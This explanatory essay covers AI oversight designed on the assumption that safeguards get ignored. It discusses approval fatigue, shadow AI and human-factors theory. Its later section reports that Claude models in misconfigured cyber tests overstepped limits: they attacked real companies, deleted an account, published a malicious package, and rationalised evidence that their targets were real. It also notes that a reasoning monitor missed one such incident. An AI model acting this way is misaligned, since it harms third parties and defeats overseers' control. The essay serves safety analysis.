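# Designing AI oversight that assumes some safeguards will be ignored or bypassed

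## What does it mean to plan for broken rules?

Oversight of an AI system is how people keep its actions within acceptable bounds. Much of it depends on someone following a rule, such as reading a warning, leaving a filter on or staying within a permission. Planning for broken rules means assuming that some people, and sometimes the AI system itself, will not follow them, and designing everything else so that little harm results. Road engineers, hospital safety researchers and designers of industrial machinery developed this idea in their own fields before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

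A programmer who asks an AI system to tidy up a software project may have to approve each command before it runs. The programmer might read the first dozen requests with care but approve the hundredth without reading it, because the earlier ones were harmless and there is work to finish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding assistant approve 97% of its permission requests, though most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

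The AI system in this case is an agent, which means it acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files. The programmer who gives it tasks is its user. The operator is whoever runs the agent in an organisation, here perhaps the programmer's employer. The designer builds the system and its safeguards. A safeguard is anything used to prevent, catch or limit a harmful action, such as a rule, a prompt, a filter, a permission limit or a backup. Suppose the employer keeps a backup of the project and gives the agent no right to delete shared files. Then the prompt, the backup and the access limit are each a layer, one of several safeguards that an action must get past before it does lasting harm. The practical question is how much protection the backup and the access limit can give once the user has stopped reading the prompts.

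### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason became interested in rule-breaking after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The reactor's operators had made ordinary errors, but they had also deliberately departed from safe procedure, and Reason thought the two should be treated as distinct.

An error is an unintended failure. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. A slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as hitting the approve key when meaning to refuse an agent's request. A lapse is forgetting a step, such as withdrawing access that the agent needed for a single job. A mistake is doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right, such as approving a deletion because the folder seems to hold only copies.

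A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent", meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm that occasionally follows. The Chernobyl operators, for example, broke rules while trying to finish testing an electrical device that was itself a safety measure. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) divides violations into routine, situational and exceptional, and Reason adds optimising violations.

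A routine violation is one that has become the normal way of working. People break the rule to save effort, because they think it is too strict, or because they see that nobody enforces it, and newcomers learn the shortcut as if it were part of the job. Reason compares this to a city park where walkers have worn muddy tracks across the grass because they prefer those routes to the architect's paths. The same thing happens when a team of programmers all approve an agent's requests without reading them and new colleagues pick up the habit.

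A situational violation occurs when someone breaks a rule because following it would make the job impossible or impractical. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to fasten unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter who obeyed the rule could not join those wagons. A sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's tools away from anything they could damage, can create a similar problem. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A user who has a deadline tonight and a task the sandbox isn't configured for will be tempted to run the agent outside it.

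Optimising violations serve a personal goal that has little to do with the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Reason mentions mariners who sail close to another vessel to show off their ship-handling, a habit that contributed to several collisions. An engineer who runs an agent on a live customer system to see what it can do would be another example. Reason hesitates to call this a separate type and treats it more as a reminder that people at work pursue several goals at once.

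Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong. At Chernobyl, the operators should have abandoned the test when power fell dangerously low, but they improvised and shut down one safety system after another. An AI counterpart would be an engineer who, during a 3 a.m. outage, gives an agent full administrative rights in the hope that it will find the fault.

Responding to broken rules by writing more rules tends to backfire, as Reason explains. After an accident, someone amends the procedures to forbid the actions that contributed to it, so the range of allowed actions shrinks year by year, while the range the work requires may not. Eventually people cannot do the job within the rules. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules, and 80% thought the rules were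 mainly about pinning blame. An operator who adds another confirmation prompt after every incident may create the same problem. Better procedures do help in places. *Bending the rules* (2016) links routine violations to poor procedures, and situational ones to special circumstances that the procedures cover badly. But no procedure covers everything, and exceptional violations happen in situations that nobody thought to cover.

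A violation need not do harm by itself. On Reason's account, the shunters died because of errors they made while standing where the rules forbade them to stand. A violation makes a later error more likely to do serious harm, and how much harm depends on the surroundings. Likewise, approving the hundredth request unread destroys nothing if the request is harmless. Lasting harm occurs only if the agent's command in that request is bad and the受affected folder has no backup. This is the main reason to think that a designer can tolerate many violations if the surroundings limit the damage from errors.

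Agents also break rules. It is hard to say whether an agent's departure from its instructions counts as deliberate, but a designer can often leave that question open, because a deleted folder is lost either way.

Attackers differ from ordinary violators. Reason puts sabotage and terrorism in a category of their own, and NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, also separates sabotage from human error because the saboteur's action achieved exactly the damage it was meant to cause. Ordinary violators want to get something done by the easiest route, and will generally take a safe route if it is the easiest. An attacker looks for a weak point and, if one attempt fails, tries elsewhere. A backup that rescues a careless user may well be an attacker's first target, so the fact that a design withstands carelessness is weak evidence that it withstands attack.

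### Four ways a safeguard fails

Errors and violations describe what people do. It also helps to ask what happened to the safeguard. People may have ignored it, switched it off or bypassed it, or it may never have worked.

A safeguard is ignored when it works but nobody acts on it. HSE describes a plant operator who disregarded a tank's high-level alarms, believing the tank could not have filled so quickly. The operator didn't know that the pipe feeding the tank was now wider, and the tank overflowed. This was a mistake rather than a violation, but an ignored warning is easily taken for disobedience.

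People may also take the more drastic step of switching a safeguard off. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the chemical plant at Bhopal had many protective measures, but economic pressure led the plant to turn some of them off, including refrigeration. In a milder parallel, Anthropic describes an option in its own coding agent that disables all permission prompts, and calls it unsafe in most situations.

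When people bypass a safeguard, it still works, but their work no longer passes through it. Hospital researchers call this a workaround. A review, *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, found that fewer than 30% of studies defined the term. Some definitions described workarounds as unsafe, while others included benefits for patients. An office worker who finds the company's agent too restricted and does the same job through a personal account with another service has worked around every safeguard the company installed.

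Finally, a safeguard may never have worked. In one of HSE's cases, a steel erector fell 20 metres to his death on a site that supplied harnesses but had nowhere to attach them. The software equivalent is a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore, or a filter that checks nothing because it was misconfigured.

Some of these failures are easier for an operator to find than others. An auditor can find a disabled safeguard by checking its setting. Ignored prompts leave a long log of approvals that looks like careful review. A workaround may leave no trace in the system it avoids, and a safeguard that never worked is hard to distinguish from one that has never been needed. An operator who counts only disabled safeguards will probably greatly underestimate how often safeguards fail.

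### Obedience or survivable outcomes

Planning for broken rules means expecting violations, like bad weather, and designing the system so that the outcome is survivable when they happen. This leads to a quite different design from treating the violation as the cause of the harm and obedience as the remedy.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, sets out the same contrast for medicine as the "person approach" and the "system approach". The person approach attributes unsafe acts to carelessness, poor motivation or recklessness, and responds with poster campaigns, more procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of litigation. The system approach assumes that people are fallible even in the best organisations. After an accident, its followers care more about how and why the defences failed than about who blundered. Reason grants that blame is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and, at least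 in Britain, is legally convenient. But it discourages the reporting that helps an organisation learn which situations lead people into error, and it is often misplaced. In aviation maintenance, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless.

Compliance-based governance of AI seeks safety by setting rules, checking that people follow them and penalising breaches. Error-tolerant design instead keeps errors and violations from causing serious harm. Sweden's Vision Zero road safety policy is the best-known public commitment to this approach. If a programmer stops reading prompts before approving them, a compliance-minded operator might send a reminder, require a typed justification and audit the logs. A designer who expects the lapse would work out what damage an unread approval could do and reduce it.

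Reason reports a test of two models of rule-breaking on 182 operators of a North Sea platform. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variance in violations. A model based on four other factors accounted for 64%: people's expectation that they would violate, their opportunity to work another way, their sense of their own skill, and the quality of planning. Combining the models raised the figure only to 67%. Reason concludes that detection and punishment bring marginal improvements.

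That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. A person's prediction that they will break a rule is very close to the behavior it predicts, which inflates the larger figure. The operators were also all supervised already, so we cannot tell from the differences among them what would happen without supervision. The result does suggest that adding more enforcement would have little effect.

Obeying a rule can also cause harm if the rule is wrong. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure told workers to gather near the galley, high on the platform. Most of those who did so died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down towards the sea and survived.

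Rules are still useful, and an organisation can use both assumptions. Reason describes error management as limiting dangerous errors and, because that will never fully succeed, containing the damage from those that still occur. HSE likewise recommends steps to detect more violations alongside error-tolerant systems. It lists the assumption "that people will always follow procedures" among the common pitfalls of risk assessment. The disagreement is about what the safety case depends on. If a deployment is safe only if users read every prompt, its safety case depends on obedience, whatever else its designer has added.

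### Layers with holes

Reason's model of layered defence is known as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system and usually have a brief effect. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers built in earlier and which can lie dormant for years. With the coding agent, approving a command without reading the prompt is an active failure, and the decision to prompt for harmless and dangerous commands alike is a latent condition behind it. Reason thought it better to target latent conditions, because people can find and fix them before anything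 happens. The model does not specify how often the holes line up. In health care, according to PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, they line up more often than they would if each slice failed independently. Several layers can therefore give much less protection than they would if their failures were independent.

The model is also a poor fit for deliberate action. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness instead. But a user who finds three safeguards irritating may well deliberately disable all three in one afternoon.

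System safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from whole systems, goes further. Nancy Leveson of MIT, a leading writer in the field, argues that safety is a problem of control, not only of preventing failures. Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, where every protective device worked as designed until the vessels gave way. During a restart, operators warmed a reactor with a chemical that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Gas built up and was trapped when an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

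Reason's latent conditions include design flaws, but an investigator using his model looks for holes in each layer of protection. An investigator using Leveson's method looks for layers that are sound individually but dangerous together. The method treats every person or program that directs a process as a controller, which acts on a model of the process and needs accurate feedback to keep that model right. A user who approves an agent's commands is a controller, and a prompt that shows a command without its likely consequences gives that user little basis for a decision. Investigators also look for routes to a loss without distinguishing intentional causes from unintentional ones, which suits agents whose intentions are unclear. Adding another layer is not always the best solution. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the same school, ranks removing a hazard above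 guarding against it with redundant protection. For example, denying an agent access to the customer database removes the need for a prompt about deleting it.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied these ideas to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe stresses that users typically have rational grounds for departing from the designer's procedures, such as time pressure or first-hand knowledge that the designer lacks. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, American investigators found that the car's design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways contrary to the maker's own warnings. Dobbe takes from Leveson the principle that people should be able to see a reversible error, and recover from it, before the consequences become unacceptable. A later paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical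 Terms* (2025), objects to calling harm "unintended" when the malfunction behind it was foreseeable. By that standard, a company that knows its users rarely refuse a prompt can hardly call the damage from an unread approval unintended.

Dobbe admits that applying system safety to AI is not straightforward, because AI systems are so flexible that they can fail in many ways. Defences also wear down over time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, especially where the pressure to cut costs dominates. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* describes the same drift in hospitals, where sustained pressure turns small departures from written procedure into accepted workarounds, and larger ones follow. A designer who measures how users behave in the first month after launch should probably expect worse behaviour later.

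## How often do people ignore or switch off AI safeguards?

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic published them in August 2026 to explain why a classifier (a model that decides whether to allow or block each action) would now review the agent's actions by default in the user's place. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people review badly.

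Users approve 97% of individual permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of the classifier. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who judges every one correctly will approve 99% of them. The approval rate looks more suspicious given that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

About 62% of users had at some time turned off some or all permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

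The 62% includes people who silenced one kind of prompt once, and the 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Some of the unchecked sessions may also run inside a sandbox, where going without prompts is sensible. Even so, a safety case that depends on users reading prompts doesn't hold for sessions that never show any.

### What 1,053 testers let through

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

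The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Sampling error on the testers' catch rate is only about two percentage points either way, so the serious doubts are about what the study measured.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and anyone who thought the test environment was disposable had little reason to refuse. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know someone is watching. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while a harmful command in real work may look routine. A developer with a year of work at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, but reaching 89% would take a very large improvement.

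Anthropic was also testing its own product on commands it had chosen. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The study compares the classifier with people's typical clicking, a lower standard than careful review.

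Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The 5% figure may still better reflect a working day, since Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily.

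### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, with 7 equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

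The comparison was not randomised because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes infrastructure, so any users who took that advice moved the riskiest work into the manual group.

Differences in how often sessions are flagged could also distort the comparison. For example, each mode might produce six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, while the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, perhaps because blocked attempts also attract flags. The harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 6% for manual mode and 2.4% for the other, even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested, which is some reassurance about the grading but not about which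 sessions were flagged. Randomly assigning users to a mode would settle the question.

### What developers report

Self-reported evidence from outside the company suggests the same pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of whom used Claude Code, among other tools. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. People therefore seem to review actions selectively, and somewhat more closely when a mistake would do more harm.

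The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise unreliable. Self-reports may also understate the problem, because people who approve without reading are unlikely to know how often they do it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A few reports fall into both groups. These reports can't show how often unread approvals end badly, because people don't report the ones that cause no harm. They do show that the damage is real and that careless users are only part of the cause.

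### Using AI that the employer forbids

Employees can also avoid an organisation's safeguards by using AI tools it has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. The newest large survey, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), covers 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore. Of those who use AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing.

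The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that, in this survey, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

Other surveys produce higher figures. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports that about two-thirds of office workers at large companies had used AI at work while believing that policy forbade it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of British employees had used unapproved tools. Much of the variation arises because the surveys asked different questions. Using an unapproved tool is a much broader category than giving it company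 secrets, and an employee can use one without knowing that a rule exists. Some of the sponsors, including PagerDuty, which commissioned the survey Janke describes, also sell products for managing AI at work. But even the lowest figure is far too high for an operator to blame on a few rogue staff.

The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey of American workers in which 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about and supported it. Such use is a routine violation in Reason's sense, and an audit that asks managers whether their teams comply would be unlikely to find it.

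### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

Even if users read every prompt, this would protect them only if they could tell a bad proposal from a good one, and recent experiments on AI advice suggest that this is hard.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 difficult two-option questions and then discuss a few of them with an AI assistant. Some participants had an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they soon learned whether to trust their assistant, and the good one persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the bad one. Without that feedback they did not learn this, and the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the good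 one.

A user who approves commands is usually closer to the second group. The command runs, nothing visibly breaks, and a deleted file may go unnoticed for weeks. Most commands approved unread turn out fine, so if anything the user wrongly learns that reading them is unnecessary.

The presence of an AI answer also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films. The researchers chose these details because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to about 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

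Better presentation may not help much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right three times in four. People overrode its wrong advice in 44% of cases with one interface and 35% with another, but they also followed more of its good advice with the second. The second interface made people defer to the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

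None of these experiments involved approving an agent's commands. The questions were deliberately hard, and a programmer may know much more about a project than these participants knew about film props. The experiments most closely resemble cases where the user doesn't understand a command, so the agent's request in effect serves as advice that the command is fine.

### Why effort runs out

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers a better explanation than laziness for why people ignore safeguards. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The answers suggested that employees weigh the burden of complying, including any burden they only anticipate, against what they personally get out of it. People accept this burden up to a threshold, and Beautement and colleagues found that compliance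 wanes beyond it. The compliance budget is the total effort a person will put into following rules before that happens.

Clicking through an agent's prompts without reading them can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that a proper reading takes 15 seconds and that a user sees 200 prompts a day. Reading them all takes 50 minutes. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the user must read for more than four hours to meet a single dangerous command, and might then fail to recognise it. The reading delays the user's own work, while much of the benefit goes to the employer, and on most days there is no visible benefit.

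A budget also means that each rule leaves less effort for the others. An operator who adds a prompt about something trivial uses up effort that the user might have given to something serious, even if the prompt is reasonable on its own.

Seventeen interviews can suggest a mechanism, but they can't measure it or show how many prompts exhaust a typical user. A larger study, *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), supports the general picture. It analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% also fits the budget idea, although boredom would produce the same decline.

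Employees who use shadow AI seem to be making the same calculation with higher stakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that employees often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones do not meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*. In the American survey, only 33% of employees said that their approved tools fully met their needs, so the rest must work with a worse tool if they follow the rule.

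Designers should be careful about inferring users' preferences from their approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. A system that treats a hundred hurried approvals as a preference, and so stops asking, removes a safeguard because the user was tired.

### Would training or sterner warnings fix it?

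Some people may ignore AI safeguards because they don't know the risks or the rules, and training or a more alarming warning might make them more careful. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's survey, 56% of AI users had received no security or privacy training on AI, and 43% of those using it at work said their employer had not clearly explained what they may share. Of those who had received cybersecurity training, 54% said they got better at spotting fraudulent messages and 49% said they set up multifactor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity. These answers are some evidence that training helps, though limited, because they are self-reported and there is no untrained group for comparison.

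Setting up a second login step, however, is mostly a one-time effort, while users must read prompts hundreds of times, with no end. Training can tell people what to look for, but it doesn't give them more time to look. Even for simple measures, knowledge often isn't enough. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026), an account of the same survey, reports that 21% of people know how to use multifactor authentication but never started using it or have stopped.

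The survey of developers is a harder test because its respondents were skilled and mostly worried. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who reported no such knowledge. This gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

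The developers who knew about incidents were no more careful than the others, which suggests that ignorance is not the main problem. This does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because careless approvers may run into more incidents, or busy teams may have more incidents and more careless approvals.

Higher stakes help a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with access to AI, the rate of declining to answer rose from 2% to 8% and the rate of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the time and got 27% right. It is unclear whether discipline deters employees. In the PagerDuty survey, 48% of those who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences,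 but the survey does not show what they did afterwards.

A more alarming prompt would probably work only for a while. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings that were repeated, and the same could happen with a red banner that appears 200 times a day. Immediate feedback, which worked in the study by Jones and colleagues, may be the most promising kind of training. An operator could occasionally show users a harmless test prompt and tell them at once if they approved something they should have refused. These tests would also take up users' attention, and it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a long day of real work.

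### Which decisions should people see?

Users turn down 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they are evidently capable of saying no.

The 39% is not a detection rate, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy or because they have changed their minds. Nobody has shown that they would spot a dangerous step buried in a plan. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are. Still, the gap suggests that people engage with plans. They have reason to, since plans come up far less often than commands, correcting one early saves work later, and a plan is about what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier does.

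The developers' accounts fit this. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% mentioned the agent misunderstanding the task or going in the wrong direction, 51% mentioned changes beyond what they had asked for, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Approving a single command requires a different sort of judgment, and the prompt usually provides less information to base it on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed existing approval designs and found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the raw one-line command shown in most prompts gives them the least. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows why a command's text is a poor guide even for an expert. The same instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending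 on what the project's scripts do. When the researchers had AI models act as approvers, those that relied on the text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones with the same wording. Approvers that could see the command's observed effects did less harm and blocked fewer safe commands.

So a designer who can count on only a little of the user's attention should probably reserve it for the aim and scope of a task, and for the few actions whose effects would be serious and hard to reverse. The developers wanted something similar, with 65% wanting the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. These few prompts should state what will change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes, whether the user can recover it. Wu and colleagues found that inspecting a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after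 a change was associated with closer review of dangerous actions.

After a user approves a plan, the agent may still do something the plan didn't mention. Asking about each step would bring back the 200 prompts, so the steps in between need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) applies the compliance budget to this kind of problem and recommends making the secure option the default, so that it takes time and effort to act insecurely. For an agent, that could mean starting each task with access to only the project folder, so that a hurried user who does nothing stays within the limit.

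## How do AI agents and the organisations running them break the rules?

A limit on an agent's access works only if somebody has set it. In the first seven months of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of several real organisations during security tests that were meant to run offline. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July and a fourth in September, and changed its view of the cause in between.

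### Four break-ins during tests

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts set no limits on where the models could look.

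Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in at least one run deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository's security removed it about an hour later. The model then entered the database of a security company that owned one of those systems. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It looked for other targets, broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

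The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

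Anthropic's first search missed this case. The company had used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

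The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be higher when a model has an open connection and a task it can't finish, because most of the runs searched may not have had both.

### Who was supposed to check?

Anthropic wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran these tests without the classifiers that normally block its released models from carrying out cyberattacks. It acknowledged that this is safe only if the test environment is sealed. The environment was Irregular's, and Anthropic's July account attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies but doesn't say which should have checked it. Either could have tested the connection before the runs, watched the logs live or read more of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely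 relied on one safeguard, the environment's configuration, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs.

The models relied on the prompt, which said they were offline, so they had a reason to think any real system they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to instruct models not to use the internet, rather than tell them that they have no access. That instruction still applies if a configuration error leaves the model online, and it doesn't mislead the model about its environment.

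The affected organisations were the last layer of protection. Two of the three in the July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The security company's scanner apparently treated packages from the repository as safe to install. The repository's automatic removal did work, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular played any part in it.

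### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its designers intend. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had found two faults in the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real (biased reasoning), and they were willing to do harm to finish the task (recklessness). Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

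The case against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems, while the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way during the incident. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

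Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but misjudged what it was permitted to do, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. A sentence about scope in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the three July incidents.

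But the effect of such a sentence may fade. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task at points where it was about to do harm. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would have come long before it mattered.

The research model had looked like the best-behaved of the three because it stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. When researchers gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. An agent that can neither finish nor quit is in a similar position to Reason's shunters, who couldn't join the wagons without breaking the rule. Letting the agent quit without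 penalty is an easy way to avoid this.

Both diagnoses therefore seem partly right, since the open connection made possible the harm that the models' conduct then caused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case that supports the second diagnosis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, but Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

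### Replaying the danger

Anthropic compared models in simulated exercises that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%.

Those rates are hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. In some of the 30%, the model might therefore have stopped if the network had been real. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking a real company.

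Anthropic also tested which of its other safeguards would have caught the original incidents. The classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and new monitors that can stop a run in progress reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

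Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account. In September, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and much more limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

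### Cheating rates across developers

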